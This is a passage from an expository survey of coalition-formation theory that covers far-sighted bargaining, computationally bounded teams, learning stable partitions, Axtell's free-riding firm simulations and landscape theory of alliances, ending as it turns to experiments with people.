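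2. Any player may suggest a substitute, as long as it requires nobody's consent beyond those whom the original proposal needed. The substitute replaces the proposal if everyone whose consent it requires prefers it.
3. The players whose consent the surviving proposal requires vote on it. If one of them refuses, a new round starts after a short delay.

As the delay shrinks to zero, the first proposal passes in equilibrium. The threat of delay still matters, because a player who refuses would have to go through another round.

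Heitzig assumes that total pay is highest in the grand coalition, that players can make side payments of any size, and that every signatory gets a positive share of the gain from an agreement. In this model, once the players form the grand coalition, they never leave it, however patient they are.

Under unanimous exit, the grand coalition lasts because everyone would have to gain from ending it, which is impossible when total pay is already at its maximum. Under unilateral exit, a player who would gain by ending a smaller agreement inside the grand coalition could have ended that agreement just before the coalition formed, with the same result. The player would have proposed that instead, and the grand coalition would not have formed. A player who would gain by ending the outermost agreement would not have signed it.

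Leaving aside exact ties under unilateral exit, the players can settle only in the grand coalition, because from any other state a single agreement among all of them would raise everyone's current payoff. They therefore either reach the grand coalition or keep signing and ending smaller agreements forever.

### When the grand coalition forms

Three players always reach the grand coalition, again leaving aside ties. They could avoid it forever only if some pair kept signing and ending an agreement, but the pair's members cannot gain from both signing and ending it. Very impatient players also reach the grand coalition, however many there are, if every agreement benefits its signatories. They never end an agreement, so n players need at most n − 1 moves.

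Under unanimous exit, players reach the grand coalition, however patient they are, if each prefers every version of it to every smaller arrangement. This condition is strong and fails even for the three countries above. C gets 4.5 when A and B cooperate without it, but only 4 in the grand coalition that forms when C pairs with B before A joins.

Heitzig leaves open whether four or more players can go on forever without forming the grand coalition. They cannot do so by repeating a fixed cycle of moves. Each player's value must return to its starting level over the cycle, so at some point the next move does not raise it. The player would then rather stay put or make a different move, and the bargaining rules give it some chance of getting what it prefers. An endless cycle would therefore have to involve chance.

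An earlier version of the model allowed a fixed cycle, in which two pairs took turns signing and ending their agreements, but it used a weaker test of which moves are worth making. Heitzig searched several hundred random cases of each of two four-player economic models and found no equilibrium that cycled.

The grand coalition is harder to guarantee when players are patient, because they lose less by holding out for a better share. In one period outside it, the group loses 1 − δ times the gap in total payoff. With no agreement, the three countries produce 7.5 instead of 13.5, so they lose 3 from a period of delay if δ = 0.5 but only 0.06 if δ = 0.99. Shorter gaps between offers also raise δ, so faster negotiations, for instance between automated negotiators, make the grand coalition harder to guarantee too. However, if patient players do eventually reach it, they lose little from the delay.

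Changing the sharing rule can remove much of this difficulty. In the agreements described so far, the signatories split the gain in present pay. Heitzig also considers agreements that split the gain in long-run value, which is what the players care about. Forming the grand coalition then benefits every player whenever it raises their total long-run value. If every agreement also leaves its signatories jointly no worse off in the long run, nobody gains by ending one, and the players reach the grand coalition within n − 1 moves, at any level of patience and under either exit rule.

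That additional condition depends on how the players will behave, so nobody can check it from the payoffs alone. The case in which very patient players split present gains and can each leave at will also remains unsolved, though Heitzig considers it the most realistic one for the carbon markets.

### Noise and the limits of foresight

With logit choice, under which agents sometimes accept a loss, every proposal has some chance of passing, including one to end the grand coalition, so no state lasts forever. Under unanimous exit, the grand coalition ends only if at least one player accepts a loss. When noise is low, Heitzig's bound on the probability that the players agree to end it falls exponentially as noise falls further. But the exponent is proportional to δ(1 − δ), which is about 24 times smaller at δ = 0.99 than at δ = 0.4, so patience weakens this protection.

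In one simulation with four firms and a lot of noise, the firms first formed a grand coalition that lasted only eleven periods. They later formed it again with a different internal structure and kept it until the simulation ended after 1,200 periods.

Under unilateral exit, noise can produce cycles that would not occur without it. With payoffs chosen to favour the cycle of two pairs and an intermediate noise level, the players spent 18% of their time in that cycle and 82% in the grand coalition. When Heitzig reduced the noise to a sixteenth of that level, the cycle's share fell below 0.01%.

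Agents with full foresight must all hold the same correct beliefs about where each state will lead, and there are 52 possible states with four players and 41,106 with six. Heitzig considers this assumption a more serious weakness of the model than its fixed bargaining weights, especially when the negotiators are software agents that different people have designed independently.

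## How do agents choose teams when they do not know what a team is worth?

Heitzig's far-sighted players have to predict one another's moves, but they know what every agreement would be worth to them. Agents often don't know this. Two delivery companies may have all their addresses and lorries on file and still be unable to say what a merger would save, because finding the best routes takes more computing than they can do. More computing would not help a researcher choosing a co-author, who can only find out how good a stranger is by working with them.

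### When working out the value costs money

Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, treat computing as one of a team's expenses. Each team runs an algorithm that finds better plans the longer it runs, and pays for the computing time. As Maleki (2015), in *Addressing The Computational Issues of the Shapley Value*, describes the model, a team keeps the combined cost of its plan and its computing as low as possible. As a formula,

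v(S) = − min over t of [c(S,t) + p × t],

where c(S,t) is the cost of the plan that team S has found after t hours of computing, and p is the price of an hour. The minus sign turns a cost into a value.

Suppose that with one hour of computing, each of two delivery companies can find routes that cost 100. A joint plan for all their deliveries costs 210 after two hours of computing and 180 after ten.

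| Price of an hour | Two separate companies | Joint plan, 2 hours | Joint plan, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 212 | 190 |
| 4 | 208 | 218 | 220 |

At a price of 1, the companies save 12 by merging. At a price of 4, the best joint plan costs 10 more than working separately, although the lorries could still drive less if the companies merged.

Sandholm, Larson and colleagues argue in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* that a merger can do harm, because a larger team may have a harder problem to solve or too little time to coordinate. A traditional argument holds that a merger can never do harm, because the merged team can always use its members' separate plans. In the example, a merged company that copied the two separate plans would break even at 208, and it would lose money only if it insisted on planning all the deliveries together.

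The price of computing can also determine whether the core is empty. Suppose any two of three companies can save 90 with a plan that takes 2 hours to compute, and all three can save 150 with a plan that takes 8 hours. If an hour of computing costs p, a pair is worth 90 − 2p and the trio is worth 150 − 8p. As in the example of the three workers, the trio can be stable only if it is worth at least one and a half times as much as a pair, which is true when p is at most 3. When p is between 3 and 45, the core is empty. When p is 45 or more, no team saves more than it spends on computing, so all three companies stay alone, and that partition is in the core.

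Sandholm and Lesser conclude that the best partition and its stability depend strongly on the price of computing and on how quickly the agents' algorithms improve their plans. They tested the theory on vehicle routing, with real data from five dispatch centres. The routing problems were too large for any centre to solve exactly with the technology of the time, but five centres have only 52 possible partitions, so it was practical to consider them all.

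Their model assumes that agents know in advance how good a plan they will get from any given amount of computing, and does not cover how agents decide what to compute. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) make that decision part of the game. Two agents have until a deadline to compute, and each can work on its own problem, the other's problem or the joint one. One agent then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to use the joint plan it has found. If the other refuses, each carries out its own plan.

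For example, suppose two dispatch centres each have ten hours of computing time, enough for a centre either to reduce the cost of its own routes from 120 to 100 or to find a joint plan that costs 180. If they know which centre will make the offer, the proposer works on the joint plan and the other centre works on its own routes. The other centre will then pay up to 100 towards the joint plan, so the proposer charges it 100 and pays only 80. If the other centre had also worked on the joint plan, its own routes would still cost 120, and the proposer could charge it that much. Computing therefore affects an agent's bargaining position as well as the quality of the plan.

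The result changes if a coin toss after the deadline decides who proposes. If both centres have worked on the joint plan, the proposer pays 60 and the other pays 120, an average of 90. A centre that worked on its own routes instead would pay 100, so neither wants to switch, even though they are duplicating each other's work.

### Dividing a value that nobody can compute exactly

Shapley pay requires the value of every group within a team, but there may be too many groups, or each value may be hard to compute. Maleki deals with the first problem by sampling. An agent's Shapley pay is an average of its marginal contributions, so a random sample of them gives an estimate. With a sample of 26,492, the estimate is within 1% of the contributions' range with 99% confidence, whatever the number of agents.

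Sampling does not help if even one group's value is too hard to compute. Maleki's example is a block of 15 apartments that get a discount on electricity if they coordinate their air conditioning to keep the block's total load below a limit. A computer finds a reasonably good schedule for each group of apartments, and the Shapley formula uses the values of these schedules because the best ones are unknown. Shapley values are additive, so each apartment's calculated value equals its value under perfect planning minus its Shapley share of the loss from imperfect planning. An apartment that makes the schedules harder to optimise therefore bears more of the loss, although nobody can calculate that share separately from the value under perfect planning.

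### Too many partitions to compare

Even a planner who can look up the value of any team may have too many partitions, or ways of dividing the agents into teams, to compare. Ten agents have 115,975 possible partitions, and Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for a complete search at about 15 agents. They show that if no team has a negative value, examining 2^(n−1) partitions of n agents is enough to find one whose total value is at least 1/n of the highest possible. For ten agents, examining 512 of the 115,975 partitions guarantees at least a tenth of the optimum.

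1. Examine the grand coalition and every division of the agents into two teams. There are 2^(n−1) of these partitions, and every possible team appears in one of them.
2. Let V be the highest total among them. No team can be worth more than V, because the partition that contains it is worth at least as much as the team.
3. The best partition has at most n teams, each worth at most V, so its total is at most n × V.

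No better guarantee is possible after this search. Suppose there are n agents, with n at least three, and each produces 1 alone while every larger team produces nothing. The best total is n, but the planner has seen no total above 1. A planner that searches fewer partitions cannot guarantee anything, because a team it has not seen could be worth any amount.

For ten agents, examining one more partition, the one in which everyone is alone, lowers the bound from 10 to 5. If nobody is alone in the best partition, it has at most five teams, each worth at most V. If somebody is alone, it has at most four larger teams, and the agents who are alone produce at most V between them. By the formula of Sandholm and colleagues, lowering the bound further to 3 requires examining another 795 partitions, those with eight or nine teams.

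The order of the search affects what a planner can guarantee. A planner who starts with everyone alone and considers larger and larger mergers, as agents do in many earlier models, reaches the grand coalition last and can guarantee nothing until then.

These guarantees concern total value, so agents may still leave the teams the planner assigns them. In the first section's game with agents a, b and c, the grand coalition had the highest total utility, but b preferred to be alone. A partial search also cannot rule out objections, since an agent may point to a team in a partition nobody has examined. Sandholm and colleagues' protocol therefore forbids such objections. An agent can still opt out, but it receives only what it can produce alone, assuming agents make no deals outside the protocol.

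Self-interested agents may also skip their share of the search or misreport what they found. Under the protocol, a randomly chosen agent, the inspector, can repeat another agent's search and collect a penalty if it finds a better partition than the one reported. Suppose a search costs 1, the penalty is 100, and checking always exposes an agent that skipped its search. In equilibrium, the searcher skips its search 1% of the time and the inspector checks 1% of the time. At these rates, the inspector expects to collect 1 by checking and the searcher expects to lose 1 by skipping. Both amounts equal the cost of a search, so neither agent gains by changing how often it searches or checks. A higher penalty reduces both percentages.

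### Learning what partners can do

When an agent does not know how able its potential partners are, it can assign probabilities to their abilities and revise them as it works with different partners. *Learning Hedonic Games* (Sliwinski and Zick) cites Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2004) for this Bayesian approach. Each agent has a type, such as its level of skill, which the others cannot see. The agents form teams, observe the results, update their beliefs about one another's types and form teams again.

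Chalkiadakis and Boutilier adapt the core to this setting. An outcome is in the Bayesian core if there is no group whose members all believe they would do better by forming their own team. Sometimes an outcome is stable only because the agents' beliefs differ. Suppose agents a and b each earn 5 alone, and together they would produce 12 if b is skilled and 4 if not. Agent b knows that it is skilled, but a thinks there is only a 50% chance and so expects them to produce 8. If they have to agree in advance on what percentage each will get, a wants more than 62.5% and b wants more than 41.7%, so they work alone. Both would gain if b could guarantee a wage of 5.5 to a, because b would keep 6.5.

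To learn about a new partner, an agent must give up a period with a familiar one. Suppose a worker earns 5 per period with a familiar partner. A project with a newcomer pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds 80% of the time if the newcomer is skilled and 20% of the time if not, and the worker thinks there is a 30% chance that the newcomer is skilled. The worker therefore expects 3.8 from the first project, so a myopic worker stays with the familiar partner.

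One success would raise the probability that the newcomer is skilled from 30% to 63%, and the expected pay from the next project to about 5.8. One failure would lower the probability to 10%, and the worker would go back to the familiar partner. With three periods left, trying the newcomer is not worth the initial loss. With four periods left, it raises the worker's expected total pay slightly, from 20 to 20.08.

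A worker who never tries the newcomer gets no evidence that could change its mind, so a team can last because of a false belief. Similarly, agents on a network may stay in their teams because they have not met better partners. If agents can see how other agents' projects turn out, each may also prefer to let somebody else take the risk of working with the newcomer.

Models of agents who do not know what a team is worth often assume a common prior, meaning that all agents start with the same beliefs and differ only because they later receive different information. Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, consider this highly improbable in practice and argue for modelling private and differing initial beliefs. They also point out that each agent's best choice keeps changing when many agents learn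 at the same time. They think a method can be useful even if the learning agents do not converge to an equilibrium.

### Stability learned from a sample of teams

Sliwinski and Zick do not assume that agents start with beliefs about what teams are worth. Their method proposes a partition after seeing a random sample of teams and how much each member values the team. The sample comes from an unknown probability distribution D, which might reflect who has worked together in the past. A partition is approximately stable if a new team drawn from D would block it with probability less than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method must find such a partition or correctly report that the core is empty. For example, if ε = 5% and δ = 1%, it has at least a 99% chance of giving a correct report or finding a partition that fewer than one in twenty teams drawn from D would break up.

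Testing a partition that has already been proposed takes few draws. If at least 5% of draws produced a blocking team, the chance of seeing none in 90 draws would be below 1%. Choosing a partition to fit the sample takes more draws, but *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) shows that the number needed grows only linearly with the number of agents, whatever their preferences.

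The proof limits how freely the choice of partition can determine which teams block. Suppose that for each team on a list, there is a partition that every other team on the list blocks but this one does not. Some member of this team must then value its place in that partition at least as much as this team, but less than any other listed team that includes it. This team is therefore that member's least favourite of the listed teams that include it. Each agent can have only one such least favourite, so the list cannot contain more teams than there are agents.

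The harder task is to find a partition that no sampled team blocks. Sliwinski and Zick note that this is possible for every class of games if teams can divide their value freely. For example, if the planner knows the grand coalition's value, it can look for a way to divide that value that gives each sampled team at least what the team could produce. If no such division exists, the core is empty.

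In hedonic games, the answer depends on the agents' preferences. The table combines results from Sliwinski and Zick with those in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* by Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023). The middle column shows whether a reasonably small sample is enough to predict agents' values for other teams drawn from D. The last column shows whether such a sample is enough to find an approximately stable partition.

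| What agents care about | Predict values | Find a partition |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or average of their values for teammates | yes | no |
| Their least favourite teammate | yes | no |
| Number of teammates | yes | no |
| Number of friends and enemies | yes | yes |
| Their favourite teammate, then a smaller team | yes | yes, if values reveal whether two teams have the same favourite |
| The best group within the team, then a smaller team | no | yes, under a similar condition |
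| The worst group within the team, then a larger team | no | yes, if values for being alone are known |

Sliwinski and Zick use five agents in a ring to show why good predictions may not be enough. Each agent values one neighbour at 2 and the other at 1, and the sample contains only pairs of neighbours. If agents value non-neighbours at −4, the core is empty because, whatever the partition, at least one of the five pairs blocks it. If they value non-neighbours positively, everyone's favourite team is the grand coalition, which is therefore in the core. The sample is the same in both cases, so either answer based on it could be wrong. The core is not empty if the values are positive, and the grand coalition is not stable if they are −4, because each of the five pairs would prefer to leave it.

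A proposed partition may contain teams that never appeared in the sample, so their values must be estimated. If the estimates do not overstate what agents get from their proposed teams, a partition that is stable under the estimates is also approximately stable in reality. When agents judge a team by its worst member, the estimates can meet this condition, but the method still fails because it cannot always tell whether the core is empty. Fioravanti and colleagues show that the method can succeed for these preferences if every possible team has some chance of appearing in the sample.

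Conversely, a planner can sometimes find a partition without predicting agents' values. In the last row of the table, agents mainly want to avoid certain people or groups and otherwise prefer larger teams. The algorithm of Fioravanti and colleagues discards every sampled team with a member who would rather be alone. It then repeatedly picks the remaining team with the most unplaced members and puts those members together. A discarded team cannot block the result, because nobody ends up worse off than alone. In any other sampled team, the first member to be placed joined a team at least as large, and so has no reason to leave.

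Restricting who can work together can also help. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* refers to an algorithm from *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (2018) for agents on a tree network.

A partition that meets the 5% standard can still break up, because one blocking team is enough. Ten agents can form 1,023 different teams, and if all are equally likely to be drawn, up to 51 of them could block the partition. Agents who want to leave also do not pick their new teammates at random from past teams. Two people who have never worked together can still meet and decide to leave, even though the distribution D may give their team a probability of zero. The guarantee is more useful when opportunities to form new teams arise in much the same way as the sampled teams did.

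### What past projects must include

*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) studies moves by single agents instead. In Cohen's example, a consulting firm has records of past projects and wants to assign staff to teams that nobody will want to leave. The firm cannot collect more data because trial projects would cost too much. A consultant may belong to several teams at once, such as one in finance and one in logistics, and two colleagues may get on better in one team than in the other.

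Any two agents value each other equally within a given team, so, as in other symmetric games, a Nash stable outcome exists but can be hard to find. Cohen therefore looks for an approximately stable outcome, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by moving. Sliwinski and Zick also use ε to define approximate stability, but theirs limits the probability of drawing a team that wants to leave, however much its members would gain.

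How much the firm can learn depends on how detailed its records are. Suppose a consultant has always worked with both Ana and Ben and reports a total satisfaction of 1. The consultant may like Ana and be indifferent to Ben, or the other way round. More projects with both of them would not show which is true, but separate ratings for Ana and Ben would. Cohen's efficient method for separate ratings therefore needs a weaker condition on the data than the method for totals.

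With separate ratings, the records must cover the kinds of teams that could arise when one person moves. If a move would create a finance team of six, the firm needs past results from finance teams of that size. Cohen proves that no weaker condition is enough, however many records the firm has. The firm therefore needs more than records of the teams it intends to form, because whether people stay also depends on how they would fare in the teams they could move to.

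## Can teams keep changing forever while the population looks steady?

When three agents keep changing partners, no pair lasts, but there is always one pair and one agent alone, so a record of team sizes would show no change. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) describes a similar pattern in a population of a million agents. The agents keep changing teams and every team eventually breaks up, but the share of teams of each size becomes stable. Unlike agents in a hedonic game, these agents also choose how hard to work, so what a team offers its members depends on how they respond to one another.

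### How hard an agent works

Each agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and keeps the rest of its time free. If the efforts in a team add up to E, the team produces E². Two agents who each put in 1/2 produce 1/4 each when they work alone but 1 in total when they work together. If a team of N members shares its output equally, each member's utility is

U = (E²/N)^θ × (1 − e)^(1−θ),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values income compared with free time.

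Let R be the total effort of the agent's teammates, so that E = e + R. A myopic agent assumes that R will stay the same. Taking the logarithm of U and setting its derivative with respect to e to zero gives

2θ/(e + R) = (1 − θ)/(1 − e).

The left side is what the agent gains from a little more effort, and the right side is what it loses in free time. Solving for e gives its best effort:

e = [2θ − (1 − θ)R]/(1 + θ), or zero if this is negative.

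An agent with θ = 0.7 puts in 0.82 when working alone, 0.47 if its teammates put in a total of 2, and nothing if they put in 4.67 or more. In the last case it is a free rider, because it receives a full share without contributing.

Teams therefore work less than their members would like. Two agents with θ = 0.5 each put in an effort of 1/2 and get a utility of 0.5. If both put in 2/3, each would get 0.54, but either could then gain by working less.

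Axtell's 2002 model mixes equal shares with pay in proportion to effort. If all pay were proportional, no agent's effort would fall below θ, so agents would not free ride completely. But to pay this way, a team would have to measure each member's effort, which Axtell points out is often impossible, as in a football team.

### How a successful team loses its best workers

An example from *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents* (Axtell, 1999) follows one team with equal shares. Here a team produces E + E², so an agent working alone does better than in the 2002 model. Four agents with θ of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 work together, and others then join. The last four columns give the original members' utilities.

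| Event | Output | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four work together | 6.74 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| An agent with θ = 0.75 joins | 8.41 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Another with θ = 0.75 joins | 10.09 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| An agent with θ = 0.55 joins | 10.09 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| The agent with θ = 0.9 leaves | 7.52 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
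| The agent with θ = 0.8 leaves | 5.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 | – | – |
| For comparison, working alone | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |

The first newcomer joins because the team offers it a utility of 1.23, compared with the 0.88 it would get working alone. The two newcomers with θ = 0.75 work hard enough to benefit everyone, although the original members respond by working less. After the second one arrives, the agent with θ = 0.6 stops working altogether.

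The agent with θ = 0.55 then joins and contributes nothing. Output stays the same, but each member's share falls from a sixth to a seventh. The agent with θ = 0.9, who works hardest, would now do better alone, so it leaves. Output drops, and the next hardest worker leaves too. The two members with θ = 0.75 are then almost indifferent between staying and working alone.

The team cannot prevent this because anyone may join. If teams could refuse newcomers, Axtell notes, the agents could sort themselves into stable teams whose members all have the same θ. Agents with θ above about 0.8 would do better in these teams than in the changing population, but most others would do worse because they would lose their hard-working teammates.

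### Efforts that swing back and forth

Large teams can also be unstable when nobody joins or leaves. Suppose all N members have the same θ and revise their efforts at the same moment, each responding to what the others did last time. If every member has just put in slightly too much, each now cuts its effort by (N − 1)(1 − θ)/(1 + θ) times the excess. When this factor is above 1, the correction is larger than the original error, the next one is larger still, and the efforts swing more and more widely. They settle only if

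N < 2/(1 − θ).

For θ = 0.7, the largest such team has six members. The 1999 model also gives these agents a limit of six, and their utility is highest in a team of five. Adding two newcomers to a team of that size therefore makes it unstable.

These swings depend on members revising at the same time. If they take turns and each knows the current total, every revision raises the function

sum over members i of [2θ(i) × e(i) − (1 + θ(i)) × e(i)²/2]/(1 − θ(i)), minus the sum of e(i) × e(j) over all pairs.

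This is a potential function with a single peak, so efforts converge for any team size. In Axtell's simulations, agents become active at random times, so free entry and exit probably do more to break up teams than swings in effort do.

### Steady sizes, short-lived teams

In the 2002 simulation, a million agents start alone, with θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. In each period, every agent has the same chance of waking up. When an agent wakes, it calculates its best effort in its current team, compares the result with what it could get in one randomly chosen team, and takes the better option. After an initial phase, the distributions of team sizes, lifetimes, efforts and utilities stop changing. Most teams are small, a few have thousands of members, and very few last as long as 80 periods. Axtell reports that no team is stable, because successful ones keep attracting members until they are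 too large.

In the 1999 simulation, with 1,000 agents and equal shares, teams have about four members on average and last 23 periods. One fairly typical agent with θ = 0.7 changes teams nine times in 30 periods. About two-thirds of agents put in little or no effort at any moment. Incomes and utilities are skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. Agents with the same preferences can have quite different utilities depending on their team.

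The distribution of team sizes stays steady because about as many teams grow or shrink into each size as out of it. The distribution also depends on the agents pursuing their own interests. When Axtell had agents choose their teams at random but still choose the effort level that was best for them, teams of more than nine or ten members were rare. Whether the agents began alone, in random groups or all in one team made little difference after a few dozen periods.

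In *120 Million Agents Self-Organize into 6 Million Firms*, Axtell (2016) runs the equal-shares model at the scale of the US private sector. Each month, 4% of the agents compare staying at their current firm with joining the firms of two to six acquaintances or starting their own.

| | United States | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 115 to 120 million | 120 million |
| Firms with employees | 5.7 to 6 million | about 6 million |
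| Workers who change employer each month | nearly 3 million | just over 3 million |
| New firms each month | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Employees of the largest firm | about 1.3 million | around 1 million |

In both the data and the model, the number of firms with at least s employees is roughly proportional to 1/s, so about half as many firms have at least 200 employees as have at least 100.

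The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Axtell chose about a dozen parameters to fit the data. He chose the 4% figure, for example, to make job tenure in the model match that in the US. Some details still don't fit, such as the number of workers who leave growing firms, which is too low in the model. The model shows that self-interested moves alone can produce this much turnover, without outside shocks, but not that free riding is why Americans change jobs.

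### Countries that settle into two camps

A distribution of sizes would be of little use for alliances between countries, because it matters which countries are on which side. Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett's landscape theory, from 1993, predicts a stable partition into two camps. Each pair of countries has a propensity p(i,j), positive if they tend to cooperate and negative if they tend to clash, and each country has a size s(i). Country i's friction is the sum of s(j) × p(i,j) over all countries j in the other camp, so friends in that camp raise it and enemies there lower it.

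Countries are myopic and switch camps one at a time whenever this lowers their own friction. The energy of an alignment is the sum of s(i) × s(j) × p(i,j) over all pairs in different camps. Because propensities are mutual, every switch lowers the energy, so the switching must end, as in symmetric hedonic games. The "landscape" is the energy of all possible alignments, and the countries move downhill until they reach a low point.

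Seventeen European countries can form at most two camps in 65,536 ways. Using data from before the Second World War, Axelrod and Bennett found that only two of these alignments were ones no country would want to leave. The one with the lower energy matched the wartime sides of every country except Poland and Portugal. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions* notes that a refined version of the model was later applied to companies that formed rival alliances over UNIX standards.

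Hatamian (2005), in *Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization*, traces the error about Portugal to the model's assumptions. Either allowing countries to be neutral or accounting for the distance between them moves Portugal out of the Axis camp. But finding a change that corrects one known error is easier than predicting the next alignment.

The physicist Serge Galam raises a more basic objection. The theory borrows from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which each atom points up or down and some pairs of atoms tend to align while others tend to point in opposite directions. In a true spin glass, these tendencies conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all. Three countries that are all enemies have the same problem, since two of them must share a camp. Galam (1998), in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"*, argues that the propensities Axelrod and Bennett derived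 from their data contain no such conflict, although most of their conclusions depend on it.

Axelrod and Bennett (1998) replied in *Response to Galam's Comment* by pointing to the model's successful predictions. Galam's objection makes the wartime prediction less informative, though not wrong. If the countries' ties already divided them neatly into two camps, many other methods would have found the same division.

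### Why countries might keep switching

*Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (Vinogradova and Galam, 2012) studies countries whose ties conflict. Its example is England, Spain and France between 1521 and 1604. The tie values are only illustrative: −3 between England and Spain, −2 between Spain and France, and −1 between England and France. A country's payoff is the sum of its ties to countries in its own camp minus the sum of its ties to those in the other.

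| Camps | England | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and France against Spain | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Spain and France against England | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| England and Spain against France | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| All three together | −4 | −5 | −3 |

Each country would most like to be alone, with its two enemies together on the other side, so no division can be best for all three. More generally, no division can be best for every country in a closed loop whose ties multiply to a negative number.

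Myopic countries would still settle, whatever their starting point, with England and France against Spain, because any switch from there would lower the switcher's payoff. Vinogradova and Galam assume instead that countries look ahead and will accept a temporary loss to reach their best position. England leaves France for Spain, and its payoff falls from 2 to −2. Spain then gains by leaving England for France, which raises England's payoff to its maximum of 4. But France prefers England to Spain, so it switches, and England and France are again allied against Spain, as they were at the start.

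This manoeuvre is probably not rational. If each stage lasts equally long, England receives −2, 4 and 2, a total of 4, instead of the 6 it would have received by staying with France. England gives up 4 for one period to gain 2 per period, so it gains overall only if Spain and France then stay together for more than two periods, and France can gain by leaving at once. Unlike Heitzig's far-sighted players, the countries in this model aim for their best position without adding up what they receive on the way.

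Limited foresight can stop the switching. In a simulation with nine countries, five look ahead and four switch only for an immediate gain. Six countries settle after 15 steps, despite several loops of conflicting ties. Those among the six that look ahead have reached their shared best position, and the others see no immediate gain in switching. The remaining three countries keep switching. A stronger tie between one of the six and one of the three would be enough to unsettle the six as well.

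Outside incentives could also hold an alliance together. Vinogradova and Galam only sketch this idea, in which an external force divides the countries into two new blocs and gives them practical reasons to cooperate that outweigh their history. Suppose, in the example, that an outside power gives England and France a benefit worth 3 each for as long as they are allied. England then gets 5 with France rather than the 4 it could get elsewhere, and France gets 4 rather than at most 3. Spain already has its best outcome, so no country has a reason to change sides. If the benefit ends, the incentive to change sides returns. Galam proposes a related model to explain why alliances were stable during the Cold War and why Eastern Europe fragmented after the Warsaw Pact collapsed.

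### Predicting a partition or a distribution

A stable partition is the better prediction when agents settle well before their circumstances change, which they tend to do when ties are mutual or teams can refuse newcomers. A long-run distribution is more useful when anyone can join a successful team, or when settling would take longer than the agents' preferences are likely to last. Unlike the long-run predictions for bargaining over shares, this distribution doesn't depend on agents making mistakes.

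Data on team sizes or a high rate of turnover are not enough to identify which kind of process produced them. About one in 40 American workers changes employer each month, which could mean that people never settle, or that they settle but new shocks keep disturbing them. Records that follow the same people over time could help distinguish these possibilities. If agents settle, moves should become rarer after each shock and almost stop until the next one. In Axtell's model, moves continue at much the same rate even when nothing outside changes.

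Researchers could also compare similar groups of people who were initially assigned to teams of different sizes. Agents who settle often end up in different partitions depending on their starting point and who moved first, whereas Axtell's population reaches the same distribution of team sizes from every start tested. If the groups develop similar team-size distributions while their members keep moving, a distribution is the right thing to predict.

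Free riding produces a more specific pattern. In one firm that Axtell followed through the 1999 simulation, average effort fell almost continuously while the firm was still growing, and the agents who most wanted income had the strongest reason to leave first. Job records show who left and when, but researchers would also need to measure effort to test this explanation.

For alliances, the evidence to look for would be a country that leaves a good position for a worse one and later ends up somewhere better. Researchers would need to measure the countries' ties before the switch, because otherwise they could explain any change of sides as a change in the ties.

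## Do people and language-model agents form teams as the models predict?

In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they can check whether each move was the best one available and whether the final teams are in the core. Job records and diplomatic history rarely allow this, because they rarely show what else an agent could have earned. Researchers have long run such experiments with people, and now also run them with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

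### People usually choose what pays at once

*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) analysed a laboratory experiment in which people on a network played coordination games, where each player's best choice depends on their neighbours' choices. In 96% of decisions, people chose the myopic best reply, the option that paid most given what the others were doing. They deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, as logit choice assumes. Sawa cites two further experiments, by Lim and Neary and by Hwang and colleagues, in which deviations also depended on payoffs.

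Mäs and Nax found that people's errors differed from those of a simple logit model in two ways. Some people deviated more than others, and deviations depended on the payoffs people had recently received, in a pattern that resembles trial and error. They found little sign that errors clustered in time or among neighbours, which supports the usual assumption that agents err independently.

Many long-run predictions hold in the limit as the error rate approaches zero, and 4% is far from that limit. If 20 agents each had an independent 4% chance of making a mistaken move in a round, at least one would do so in 56% of rounds. The 96% figure doesn't prove that people are myopic, because in a coordination game a player who looked several moves ahead would often make the same choice as a myopic one.

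### Core outcomes and equal shares

In a glove game, players hold left-hand or right-hand gloves, and only matching pairs have value. Suppose two players each hold a left glove, a third holds a right glove, and a pair sells for 10 euros. In the core, the right-glove holder gets all 10, because if one left-glove holder received even 1 euro, the other could offer to form a pair for less.

In *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022), people played two glove games in an interactive simulation. Core coalitions, meaning teams that belong to a partition in the core, formed in about 42% of the 62 games, so the core was a poor guide to how any single game would end.

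When the same people meet repeatedly, they may share more equally than their bargaining positions suggest. *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues, 2012) studied groups of three who played a coalition game many times. Some players were stronger than others because the teams they could form were worth more. A player could give their power to another, who then divided the team's payoff. This method was quite successful at producing efficient outcomes. Strong players often took more than an equal share in single rounds, but over all rounds the differences were small, and an equal split was the best prediction for about 80% of the groups. This was partly because players tended to withdraw their support from anyone who had divided the payoff selfishly.

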